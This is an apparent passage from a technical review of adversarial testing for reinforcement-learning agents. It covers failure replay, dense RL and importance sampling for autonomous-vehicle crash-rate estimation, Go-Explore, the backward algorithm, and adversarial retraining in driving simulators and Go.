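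The experimental results fit this calculation. Over ten seeds, agents trained with prioritized replay eventually learned to choose the safe action, but their success rate averaged 61% over training, compared with 98% for uniform replay. Better settings for α and β narrowed some of the gaps in these tests.

The remedy is to choose the state and action by prioritized replay, then draw one of the recorded outcomes for that pair at random. This brought the average success rate back to 98%. An adversary could use its failure buffer in the same way, choosing situations from the failures but training the critic on every outcome recorded in those situations, including the times the follower escaped.

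It is hard to find several records of the same situation, because exact matches almost never occur when positions and speeds are continuous. MORLOT's table of values failed for the same reason. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof used a separate neural network to group similar game screens, which reduced the damage done by rare, large penalties in four of five simple video games. It is an open question whether groups of similar traffic situations would be precise enough for a safety test, since an extra metre of gap can decide whether a car crashes.

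### Old data and repeated failures

A failure buffer fills slowly. If 1% of episodes fail and each episode lasts 100 steps, the failure buffer gains one transition per episode on average, while the ordinary buffer gains 99. If each buffer holds a million transitions, the ordinary buffer replaces its contents about every 10,000 episodes, but the failure buffer would need a million episodes to fill. Half of each batch can therefore come from attacks that the adversary stopped using long ago.

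These old transitions stay accurate as long as the tested system doesn't change, but they may be less relevant because the current adversary rarely reaches the states they record. If developers change the follower, the tester has to empty the buffers, but can start refilling the failure buffer by rerunning the recorded attacks against the new version and keeping those that still cause a crash. Rerunning 100 attacks of 100 steps takes 10,000 simulated steps.

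Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, found that replay buffers can be too large as well as too small. They tested sizes from 100 to a million transitions with Q-learning on three tasks. In a small grid world, an agent using a neural network learned nothing with a buffer of 100, probably because neighbouring steps are too similar. It learned quickly with a buffer of 10,000 but failed to find the best route with buffers of 100,000 or more.

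Large buffers also delay the effect of a rare event. If the algorithm draws one transition per step from a full buffer of m transitions, the probability of replaying a new one within k steps is

1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

With a million transitions in the buffer and batches of 256, a new collision is first replayed after about 3,900 updates on average, or 39 episodes at one update per step. Zhang and Sutton propose including the newest transition in every batch, which they call a workaround. This takes almost no computation and made learning much less sensitive to buffer size in the grid world, although it helped little in the video game Pong. It guarantees each collision only one replay, so it doesn't correct the imbalance.

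Some methods go further and favour recent data in general. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* warns that this risks forgetting older transitions that are still valuable. For an adversary, those could include the only recorded example of a particular crash.

The opposite danger is learning too much from too few failures. Suppose the first crash leaves 100 transitions in the failure buffer, and the next crash comes 100 episodes later. At one update per step, the algorithm makes 10,000 updates in between. If each update draws 128 transitions from the failure buffer, the algorithm uses each transition about 12,800 times. With uniform sampling from a full buffer of a million, it would use each transition about 256 times before discarding it. The critic can easily memorise the exact speeds and gaps of that one crash episode.

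Rebalancing towards failures can narrow the search as well as what the critic learns. The adversary learns the first attack it finds, repeats it, and fills the failure buffer with examples of the same crash. A different kind of crash that occurs once is then a single episode among thousands of near-copies. Splitting the buffer by outcome treats all failures alike, so it can increase the number of failures without adding a new kind. Separate shares for different kinds of failure, such as crashes after hard braking and crashes after gradual slowing, would protect the rare ones, but the tester would first need a reliable way to tell them apart.

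ScenePilot's retraining procedure slightly limits the repetition. When the collision buffer holds too few transitions to fill its 20% share of a batch, the algorithm includes each one once and fills the rest of the batch with ordinary transitions. With ten recorded collision transitions, each would appear once in a batch of 512 instead of about ten times, but 10,000 updates would still use each one 10,000 times. Waiting until the buffer holds several separate failures, or gradually increasing the share of failures, would reduce the repetition further. Rebalancing cannot help an adversary that has not yet caused a failure, so it needs a method that doesn't rely on replay.

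## How can an adversary learn when failures are too rare to replay?

Rare failures also hold back PPO, which has no replay buffer to rebalance. At a failure rate of 1%, about 82% of its 20-episode batches contain no failure. At a rate of one in a million, a failure occurs about once in 50,000 batches, or 100 million simulated steps. A simulator running at 20 steps a second takes 58 days to run that many steps, and PPO soon discards the batch containing the failure.

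Batches without failures also do some harm, because they make the policy drift at random. If the reward is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, every return in these batches is 0, so the advantages PPO computes are just errors in its critic. Many implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which turns even tiny errors into full-sized updates.

### Why rarer failures mean a noisier gradient

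Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, analyzed this problem for a car learning to drive. Suppose an accident has probability p and a penalty of r, and every other episode scores between −1 and 1. Accidents lower the average return by only pr, so unless r is much larger than 1/p, reckless driving can still earn a higher average return. But with a penalty that large, the variance of the return is about pr², which is larger than r. If accidents should happen less than once in a billion episodes, both the penalty and the variance have to exceed a billion.

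Rare failures make an adversary's average return hard to measure, even when the reward is modest. If the adversary earns 1 for a failure, and an episode produces one with probability p, its average return is p and the standard deviation is about √p. At p = 0.01 the standard deviation is 10 times the average, and at one in a million it is 1,000 times the average. Raising the reward to a million doesn't help, because it multiplies both numbers by a million. Measuring the average return to within 10% takes about 100/p episodes, and PPO has the harder task of estimating how that average changes with each weight in the network. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes the same effect as a signal-to-noise ratio that falls as the events become rarer.

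Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that subtracting a baseline is not enough, because the baseline has to be estimated from the same rare events. Their main remedy is to put fixed safety rules outside the learned policy, which doesn't help an adversary that has to learn to cause accidents. The variance also grows with the number of decisions in an episode, so they restructured the driving task to cut the effective number from about 250 by roughly a factor of ten, partly by making high-level decisions less often. An adversary can also make fewer decisions by holding each action for several steps, as Giamattei and colleagues recommend, and this should reduce the variance too.

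### Dense reinforcement learning

Most steps of a driving test have no bearing on a crash. If the front car is 80 metres ahead, it makes no difference whether it brakes a little or cruises. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, remove such steps from the training data. They call a state uncritical if every action in it leads to the same expected return:

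Q(s, a) = V(s) for every action a

All other states are critical. In an uncritical state, Q is the same for every action, so the state adds noise to the gradient estimate but nothing on average. Removing uncritical states therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does. Feng and colleagues prove that removing them also never increases the variance of the estimate. With one more assumption, the variance falls to at most ρ times its old value, where ρ is the share of states that are critical, so if 0.7% of states are critical, the variance falls by at least 99.3%.

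The extra assumption is that the noise from a state doesn't depend on whether the state is critical. This is reasonable at the start of training, when the critic's values are random everywhere. It becomes doubtful later, when much of the noise comes from crashes, because crashes happen in critical states, which the method keeps.

After removing the uncritical states, the algorithm links each critical state directly to the next critical one. An episode with no critical states drops out of the data completely. The critic's prediction error now spans the gap:

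δ = r + γV(next critical state) − V(current critical state)

Suppose the front car lures the follower at step 20 and the cars collide at step 60, and only steps 20, 21, 58, 59 and 60 are critical. The collision is then 4 links away from the lure instead of 40. With λ = 0.95 and no discounting, the weight of the final prediction error in the lure's advantage rises from 0.13 to 0.81.

Nobody knows Q in advance, so in practice researchers have to use a formula to identify critical states. Feng and colleagues measure whether a crash is possible within about a second. This can preserve some attacks that need preparation. In one of their simulated crashes, a car cut in and made the tested car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes into it. The algorithm skipped the 28 uncritical steps in between. But a cut-in is immediately dangerous. A front car that gently speeds up to lure the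 follower may pose no danger for several seconds, so a one-second measure could discard that step even though it matters to the attack.

Liu and Feng point out that training needs data from near misses as well as crashes, because the gradient depends on what separates the two outcomes.

To test dense learning, Feng and colleagues trained a PPO adversary to control the eight cars nearest to the tested car on a three-lane motorway. Every tenth of a second, the adversary chose one of 33 moves for each car. It received a reward of 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Ordinary PPO made no progress from the start. With dense learning, which removed 80.5% of episodes and 99.3% of steps, PPO learned to raise the crash rate.

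The two versions may not have used the same amount of simulation, though. Each round of training used 60,000 recorded steps. If the dense version counted only critical steps towards that total, it simulated about 140 times as many steps per round. The experiment would then show that dense learning learns more from each update, but not that it needs less simulation.

### Measuring the crash rate

To estimate how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic, Feng and colleagues trained a second adversary for importance sampling. For a whole episode, the importance weight is a product over all the steps:

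W = Π_t P(u_t | s_t) / q(u_t | s_t)

Here u_t is what the surrounding traffic does at step t, P is its probability in real traffic, and q is its probability in the test. If the test changed every vehicle's behaviour at every step, each weight would be a product of hundreds of factors, and a few enormous weights would dominate the estimate. So the adversary changes only one vehicle's behaviour, and only at critical moments. Everywhere else P and q are equal, so the factor is 1.

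For example, suppose real drivers in some situation cut in once in 10,000 times, and the adversary raises this to once in 10. If the vehicle cuts in, the factor is 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If it doesn't, the factor is 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. If the vehicle stays in its lane the first time, cuts in the second time and causes a crash, the episode counts as 1.11 × 0.001, or about 0.0011 of a crash.

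The adversary's reward comes from the formula for the variance of the estimated crash rate. An episode without a crash earns 0, and a crash earns

r = −W_π · W_b

where W_π is the crash's weight under the policy in training and W_b its weight under the policy that collected the data. If a crash is common in real traffic but the trained policy rarely produces it, W_π is large, and so is the penalty. Training therefore makes such crashes more frequent in the test.

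Under this reward, an adversary can earn the highest possible score, 0, by never causing a crash. When Feng and colleagues let the policy collect its own data, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by collecting all the data with a fixed policy that makes the adversarial manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments, so crashes keep appearing in the data regardless of what the trained policy would do.

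The network outputs only the probability of the adversarial manoeuvre. The criticality measure selects the vehicle and the manoeuvre, so much of the knowledge of how to cause a crash comes from that formula rather than from training.

### What the speed-up is measured against

The table shows how many test runs Feng and colleagues needed before the margin of error fell to 30% of the estimated crash rate.

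| Test | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Motorway test track, 4 km | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The comparison is with ordinary simulated traffic, not with another adversary or a guided search. It also leaves out the simulation used for training, which ran on 500 processor cores. A tester can use one round of training for several systems, since the same traffic also tested a second driving model about 1,000 times as fast as ordinary traffic did, without retraining.

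In the first row, the trained traffic raised the raw crash rate about 20,000-fold, from 1.58 in 10 million runs to 3.2 in 1,000. The speed-up was only a tenth of that because the crashes carried unequal weights, so it took about 290 of them to reach the required precision, compared with about 30 in ordinary traffic.

The track tests used a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving program, on an otherwise empty track with virtual traffic. The speed-ups were roughly a hundred times larger than in simulation, but Feng and colleagues had simplified the traffic model because the original would have required around 10,000 laps. The often-quoted range of 1,000 to 100,000 times therefore combines results from two traffic models, and the lower end is a better guide to the speed-up a realistic test would achieve.

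Feng and colleagues call the estimate "unbiased" in the sense that it has the same expected value as one from ordinary simulated traffic. If the traffic model misjudges how often real drivers make dangerous mistakes, both estimates are wrong in the same way.

### Later versions and the choice of surrogate

Calculating the criticality measure requires the tested car's probability of crashing, which is what the test is meant to estimate. Testers instead use a surrogate, a simple driving model that stands in for the tested car. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) built a test around a surrogate that was more cautious than the tested car, and the estimate did not converge to the true crash rate. The surrogate stayed safe in some situations where the tested car would have crashed, so the test hardly ever created those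 situations.

Averaging three surrogates with normal, aggressive and cautious styles gave the right crash rate for three different cars and was 27 to 36 times as fast as testing in ordinary traffic. A form of dense learning that adjusted the mixture to each car raised this to 43 to 46 times. One of the cars was identical to one of the surrogates, which made that case easy, but results for a driver trained with PPO were almost as good. The simulations covered a single overtaking scenario.

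In the newest version, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, a formula sets the adversarial moves. It scores each possible move by

(probability that a real driver makes the move) × (probability that the surrogate then crashes)

Suppose drivers brake hard 0.1% of the time, with a 20% chance of a crash, and slow gently 9% of the time, with a 0.1% chance. Multiplying each pair of probabilities gives scores of 0.0002 and 0.00009. The vehicle with the highest total score becomes the attacker and chooses maneuvers in proportion to their scores, so an attacker with these scores would brake hard 69% of the time. This sampling rule would be the best possible if the surrogate's crash probabilities were exactly right for the tested car.

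In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues also had to make ordinary traffic crash at a realistic rate. They gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a neighbouring vehicle, and adjusted those chances until the mix of crashes matched real statistics. The resulting traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

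They then tested Autoware.Universe, a newer version of Autoware, in about 3,500 simulated laps. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. They also found that the car could get stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position, which Autoware's developers fixed. But the crashes were too frequent to count as rare failures, and ordinary simulated traffic would have exposed them quite quickly. The results are therefore useful for assessing Autoware.Universe, but they are only weak evidence that the method works on a car nearly as safe as a human driver. The test also gave the car the exact positions of other vehicles, so it couldn't find faults in the car's perception.

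### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues train the adversary on failures from earlier in the tested agent's training. After 300,000 episodes of training, their simulated humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, so learning what made it fall at that stage would have taken far more episodes than training it. The same agent had fallen much more often earlier in training, and those falls were already recorded.

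They trained a network on those records to predict the probability of failure, f(x, θ), where x is the starting condition, such as the humanoid's initial posture, and θ describes the version of the agent, mainly by how far it had got in training. To search for a failure, they drew a set of ordinary starting conditions, ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with a new set until the agent failed.

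| Tested agent | Random testing | With predictor | Speed-up in episodes | Speed-up in time, including training the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198 | 27 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes | 3,100 | 61 |

These are medians over five agents. Training the humanoid's predictor took 70 minutes and the search took about 6, which is why the last column is so much smaller. The training time matters less if the predictor is reused for many searches.

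The predictor can also help estimate a failure rate. Uesato and colleagues accept each randomly drawn starting condition with probability √f, where f is the predicted risk of failure, and correct for this with importance weights. The square root keeps the test from concentrating too much on the riskiest starts. If one start has a predicted risk of 1% and another 0.01%, the test accepts the first 10 times as often, not 100 times. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. The gain is smaller than in the search because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure, while the search can stop after finding one failure.

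The whole approach rests on the assumption that weak and strong versions fail in related ways. In the ideal case, the risk splits into two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

The factor g measures how difficult each starting condition is, and h measures how fragile each version of the agent is. Weak versions provide plenty of data about g. An error in h is harmless because it scales every prediction for the final agent by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking of starting conditions.

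Training tends to remove the failures that occurred during it, so the ones that remain could be of a different kind. A simpler method in the same experiments reran the final agent from every starting condition that had caused a failure in training. For one of the five humanoids, none of those conditions caused a failure again. The predictor still needed no more than 56 episodes on average to find a failure in any of the five, so it had learned something more general than a list of old failures. This evidence comes from two tasks in which the adversary makes one choice at the start. If the predictor misses a kind of failure, the estimated failure rate will usually be too low unless the test is very long.

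### Go-Explore and the backward algorithm

Go-Explore needs neither earlier versions nor traffic data to find a failure. It was designed for video games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must complete a long series of tasks before earning any reward. It stores places it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores at random from there.

Suppose a failure requires two unlikely manoeuvres, each of which random play produces once in 1,000 attempts. Both then occur in about one episode in a million. If the algorithm has stored the situation after the first manoeuvre, it can start from there and find the second in about 1,000 attempts. The algorithm also spends attempts on stored situations that don't lead to a failure, so it needs a good rule for choosing among them.

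Koren and Kochenderfer adapted the method to a simulator whose internal state they couldn't read. Their version labels each stored situation by the time step and a rounded version of the last action, and returns to it by replaying all the actions that led there. It favours situations it has rarely visited and those with a high estimated value. The labels are crude, because two very different situations at the same time step get the same label if their last actions were similar. Replaying also takes time, since returning to step 80 means simulating 80 steps.

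The crosswalk scenario that only Go-Explore solved lasted five seconds, like the easier ones, but had 100 decisions instead of 50. More frequent decisions were therefore enough to make tree search fail, which is another reason to let an adversary act less often. When the reward did include distance, Go-Explore did worse than both PPO and tree search.

PPO found no failures without the distance reward, but a longer run might have. Each method ran for 100 rounds with a batch size of 500. If that means 500 steps, as in the researchers' later work, PPO had about 1,000 episodes in the 50-step scenario and 500 in the 100-step one.

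Collisions found by exploring at random tend to involve unlikely moves. Koren and Kochenderfer made them more plausible with the backward algorithm, which begins with one recorded failure. PPO first trains the policy from a point just before the collision, where failures, and therefore rewards, are common. The starting point then moves back gradually until the policy can cause the failure from the beginning. The policy can depart from the recording whenever another action earns more reward. This improved every collision they tried it on, whichever method had found it. But the backward algorithm used batches ten times as large as the original search, and they didn't test how much the original methods would have improved with the same extra simulation.

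The backward algorithm can also use a failure from a simulator that needs little compute to find one in a simulator that needs more. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first found collisions in a simplified simulator and used them as recordings for a more detailed one. The table shows the steps needed to find a collision.

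| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Detailed steps, PPO from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filtering of sensor noise | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| Much simpler perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The total number of steps went up in three of the four cases, so the method saves time only if the simpler simulator runs much faster than the detailed one, as it often does. On DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator from Nvidia, the backward algorithm found a collision in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours, or about nine seconds a step. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take more than four days.

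Starting from the policy trained in the simpler simulator, instead of a new one, cut the number of steps needed in the detailed simulator to fewer than 3,000 in two cases. In other cases, it prevented the algorithm from finding any failure, probably because the policy had already settled on its actions and barely explored. Koren and colleagues recommend trying the old policy first and switching to a new one if that fails.

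Some collisions occur only because the less detailed simulator is inaccurate. The algorithm stops using a recording after moving the starting point back five times in a row without causing a failure, which usually identifies these false collisions early. Failures that appear only in the detailed simulator are harder to notice because they leave no recording to start from. Koren and colleagues warn that the bias towards known failures would make the method unsuitable for estimating a failure rate.

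### What each method requires

| Method | Requires | Can estimate a failure rate | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reinforcement learning | A way to recognise critical states; for a failure rate, also a traffic model | Yes, with importance weights | Attacks that start with harmless moves |
| Criticality formula | A traffic model and surrogate drivers | Yes | Failures in situations that every surrogate handles safely |
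| Failure predictor | Records of weaker versions and control of the starting conditions | Yes | Failures unlike those of the weaker versions |
| Go-Explore | A simulator that replays actions exactly | No | Failures that depend on situations its labels can't tell apart |
| Backward algorithm | A recorded failure and a way to restart partway through it | No | Failures unlike the recorded one |

An outside tester can rarely use the failure predictor, because developers seldom share training records. The two methods that rely on a traffic model don't need those records, but they need large amounts of data on real behaviour, which exist for motorways but are much harder to get for a new kind of robot. Go-Explore and the backward algorithm need neither, but they rely on exact replay, which is impossible on a test track and fails even in a simulator if the tested system makes random choices that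 the tester can't fix in advance.

When the tester needs to estimate a failure rate, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the guided method. The tester uses the estimate from random testing if it finds several failures, and the guided estimate otherwise. This at most doubles the amount of testing, and it catches common failures that the guided method overlooked, but not rare ones.

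## Does training a system against an adversary make it safer?

Once an adversary can make the system under test fail, developers can retrain the system against it in simulation. The retrained system usually performs well against that adversary. But researchers have trained new adversaries that beat retrained systems in simulated robot contests and the board game Go, though this sometimes took more resources.

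### Retraining once or in turns

In the simpler arrangement, the tester trains an adversary against the frozen system, then freezes the adversary and resumes training the system with the adversary in the scene. Srinivasan and colleagues trained their second driver this way, among frozen adversaries, and it lasted longer than their first.

Alternating training repeats the exchange for many rounds. Each side trains against a fixed opponent during its turn, but that opponent has changed by its next turn. The tested driver is part of the adversary's environment, so retraining the driver changes that environment even though the simulator's rules stay the same. An attack that worked in one round may therefore fail in the next.

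A replay buffer mixes records from different rounds. Suppose hard braking at a gap of 10 metres made the old driver crash 80% of the time, but makes the retrained driver crash only 5% of the time. If 90% of the buffer's records of that move come from the old driver, the adversary's critic learns a value of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725, although the true value is now 0.05. The adversary will keep braking hard long after the move has stopped working. Emptying its buffer at the start of each turn prevents this.

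Keeping old records makes more sense for the driver. Earlier adversaries no longer take part in training, but their attacks are still possible on the road, so the driver should still be able to survive them. However, its critic then learns values for a mix of past adversaries instead of the current one.

PPO has the opposite problem, because its fresh batches contain no examples of earlier attacks. A driver might learn to keep a long gap because the adversary brakes hard. The next adversary cuts into the gap, so the driver shortens it, and the one after that brakes hard again. The crash rate falls each time the driver trains, but the driver ends up as vulnerable to hard braking as it was at the start.

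Training against saved opponents can break this cycle. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent on newly played hands against saved copies of itself, a league of strong agents and some hand-written weak players. A PPO driver could similarly face adversaries from earlier rounds in 5 of the 20 episodes in each batch.

### A driver that learned to slow down

Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella (2024), in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, retrained a driving agent once on a simulated two-lane motorway. The adversary drove the front car. Both agents learned with DQN, chose one of five manoeuvres every second, and drove at 20 to 30 metres per second. The adversary started from a copy of the tested agent's weights, so it could already drive.

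The adversary earned reward for speed and for staying in the right-hand lane, as the tested driver did, but without the tested driver's penalty for collisions. It also earned 1/(1 + d) while closing on the follower, where d is the distance between the cars, and lost reward for pulling away or changing lanes. A collision earned it a bonus of about a tenth of the reward collected so far. The episode ended if the follower overtook, so the adversary couldn't ram it from behind.

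Over a full 30-step episode, these rewards seem to favour escape. A crash after three steps earns at most about 6.6, while cruising at the same top speed as the follower earns almost 1 per step, or about 30 in total. The adversary learned to crash anyway, perhaps because discounting made later rewards count for little.

Ten adversaries, each from a separate training run, caused a collision in 95% of test episodes on average. A front car that chose its manoeuvres at random caused a collision in 39% of episodes, which is high given that the driver being tested had almost never hit the rule-based car it trained behind. The published starting gap of 0.5 to 2 metres may explain the high rate, since a car at these speeds covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second or less.

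Doreste and colleagues then retrained the driver ten times against their most successful adversary. All ten retrained drivers had an average collision rate of 0.00 in testing. This is good evidence that the earlier crashes were avoidable, because the starting conditions in the test came from the same range as before.

The drivers avoided collisions by slowing to 20 metres per second and staying there. The front car can't go any slower than that in the simulator, so the gap could never close. On a real road the front car can stop, and the experiment doesn't show that the retrained driver would brake for it. The driver's reward also encouraged slow driving. After rescaling, the reward was between 0.67 and 1 for every step without a collision, so 30 slow steps gave a total of at least 20, while a fast run that ended in a crash after three steps gave less than 3.

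Every test after retraining used the same adversary that the drivers had been retrained against. Nine other trained adversaries were available, and testing the new drivers against them would have required no further training.

### Drivers with altered observations

CARRL, the method in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, alternates between training a driver and training its adversary on a left turn across traffic. The adversary, trained with PPO, chooses when to interfere, in at most 5 of an episode's 30 steps, and which acceleration to induce in the driver. A gradient search through the driver's network then looks for a small change to the observation that produces that acceleration. This adversary therefore needs the driver's weights, which an outside tester may not have.

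The driver learns with SAC and draws half of each batch from attacked steps. A constraint also keeps its choices under an altered observation close to those it would make under the true one. The critic's target, as printed, assumes the adversary won't attack the next step, so the driver may underestimate the effect of several attacks in a row.

The table shows how often each driver completed the turn. The attack size caps the change to each number in the observation.

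| Driver | No attack | Size 0.03 | Size 0.05 | Size 0.07 | Speed without attack (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 18% | 13% | 10% | 13.0 |
| SAC | 89% | 43% | 13% | 9% | 12.8 |
| TD3 | 87% | 42% | 18% | 11% | 12.8 |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 96% | 68% | 48% | 39% | 12.7 |
| Earlier adversarial training | 82% | 48% | 42% | 35% | 12.7 |
| CARRL | 100% | 96% | 96% | 61% | 11.0 |

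PPO's lead over SAC and TD3 reversed at size 0.03, where TD3 also had the 24-point spread between runs described earlier. At sizes of 0.05 and above, all three failed in more than 80% of episodes, so the choice among them hardly matters.

CARRL's advantage is large and consistent, with a spread of less than a point between runs. Its driver was also 15% slower than the PPO driver, and some of the benefit could come from the lower speed, since a slower car has more time to recover from a bad decision. A comparison with an ordinary SAC driver, its reward adjusted to make it drive at 11 metres per second, would have shown how much. A safety constraint without adversarial training also did better than the earlier adversarial method at every attack size, although both varied a lot between runs at some sizes.

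The success rate fell from 96% to 61% when the attack size rose from 0.05 to 0.07. A tester who stopped at 0.05 might have concluded that the problem was solved. The published experiments don't describe training a new adversary from scratch against the finished driver, which would be the harder test.

#### An adversary that wants only collisions

Many earlier methods set up a zero-sum game, in which the adversary's reward is the driver's reward with the sign reversed. This can train the adversary to cause the wrong failures. In CARRL, the driver earns its speed divided by the maximum speed at each step, and loses 1 for a collision. A driver that moves at 80% of the maximum speed and crashes on the 15th step earns 15 × 0.8 − 1 = 11, while one that stands still for all 30 steps earns 0. A zero-sum adversary would therefore get more reward for keeping the car still than for making it crash.

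*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* used a general-sum game, where the two rewards need not sum to zero, and CARRL later did the same. The adversary earned 1 for a collision and nothing otherwise. In the earlier study, the adversary learned with SAC and could interfere at every step. One constraint on the driver kept its actions under altered observations close to its normal ones. A second used the adversary's critic to estimate danger, and required the driver's normal actions to have a low value for the adversary.

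Without an attack, the defended driver completed every turn and was only about 4% slower than the PPO driver, so adversarial training need not reduce speed as much as it did in CARRL. At the smallest attack size, 0.01, the defended driver succeeded in 96% of episodes, slightly less often than the ordinary SAC driver's 99%. At sizes 0.03 and 0.05, it succeeded in 75% and 87%, more often than any other driver.

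Oddly, the success rate rose when the attack limit grew from 0.03 to 0.05. A larger limit permits every alteration that a smaller one does, so the best attack can't become weaker. If the same driver faced both limits, the adversary at 0.05 had not learned to attack as well, and 87% overstates how safe the driver was. If the researchers trained a separate driver for each limit, the two success rates aren't comparable.

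Outdated records could have weakened the adversary. The study lists 3,000 training episodes of at most 30 steps, which would fill at most 90,000 of a replay buffer's million places. Unless the program empties the buffer between turns, the adversary's critic keeps learning from early versions of the driver that were much easier to mislead. CARRL's PPO adversary doesn't have this problem.

The two studies used the same kind of junction and share several researchers, but their ordinary drivers ranked differently. Under attacks of size 0.03 in the general-sum study, SAC succeeded in 35% of episodes, and PPO and TD3 in about 3%. That study also reports TD3's success rate without an attack inconsistently, as above 90% in the text and 74% in the table. Neither study is a reason to choose TD3 or SAC for robustness.

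TD3's results also show why a quick sensitivity check isn't enough. When the researchers slightly changed observations along the gradient of the driver's action, TD3's actions changed less than those of any other undefended driver. The trained adversary still defeated it, because small errors can add up over many steps.

#### Defences without retraining

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested defences that clean up the observations while the system runs. They ran 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence in moon-landing and motorway simulations, with agents trained by DQN, PPO and SAC. The score is the average return across attack sizes divided by the return without attack or defence, so 1 means no loss.

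The hardest attack cut SAC's score on the moon landing to 0.59, and averaging the last three observations raised it to 0.75. On the motorway, the attacks did not harm SAC, but the same averaging cut its score to about 0.54, and a detector that replaced suspicious observations cut it to about 0.16.

PPO scored exactly 1.000 on the motorway in every combination, but a driver that ignored its observations would get the same score, so this result doesn't show that PPO is robust. The attacks in this benchmark also follow the gradient of the undefended network and don't adapt to the defence, so even a good score is weak evidence of robustness to a trained adversary.

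### Do the gains last in games?

Games are better than driving for testing whether a defence lasts. Gleave and colleagues point out that even a perfect driver may be unable to avoid a determined attacker in traffic. That can't explain a system losing badly to an opponent that can hardly play in a zero-sum game with one winner.

The adversaries learned with PPO and received a reward only at the end of each contest. They trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the tested agents. In the contest where a runner must pass a blocker, retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to deal with an ordinary blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent made it forget much less, though the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

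Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original adversary had. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the original had made it fall without touching it. That may count as progress, because the retrained runner was no longer so easily confused by the sight of its opponent.

Simply varying the opponents would probably not have exposed the weakness. Opponents that moved at random or lay still beat the original runner less than 1% of the time, so it could handle strange behaviour that had not been optimised against it.

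#### Three defences in Go

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beats it by luring it into building a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Amateurs can easily beat this adversary. KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to KataGo's training, and the adversary then won none of 50 games against one retrained version. After further training against defended versions, the adversary began winning again, taking 47% of games. This took more computing for each percentage point of win rate than attacking an undefended version, and the researchers thought much more adversarial training might eventually make attacks require too much computing.

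In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection such defences could give. Their adversaries combined a neural network with tree search instead of using PPO, but also trained against a frozen opponent. A Go program's strength depends on how many positions it examines before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions.

Training KataGo on positions from a known attack stopped only that attack. A new adversary, trained with 6% of the computing used to train KataGo, beat the version from the end of 2023 in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It exploited an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones. In February 2024, the developer added examples of this attack and another new one to KataGo's training. Another ring attack then beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo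 searched 65,536 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of alternating training. The defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. By the end, it lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move, using 26% as much computing as the defender.

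The more informative test used a new adversary that had never played against the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, using less than 5% as much computing as the defender. When the defender searched 4,096 positions, the adversary won only 4%, and more training didn't help. So the nine rounds made the program harder to beat, mainly when it searched many positions per move.

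Replacing KataGo's network with a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness either. A ring attack adapted to the new program won 78% of games. Nearly all the reliable attacks in the study were variations on the ring, with different shapes and stones inside, but a human player would see them as the same trick. The programs seem to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule.

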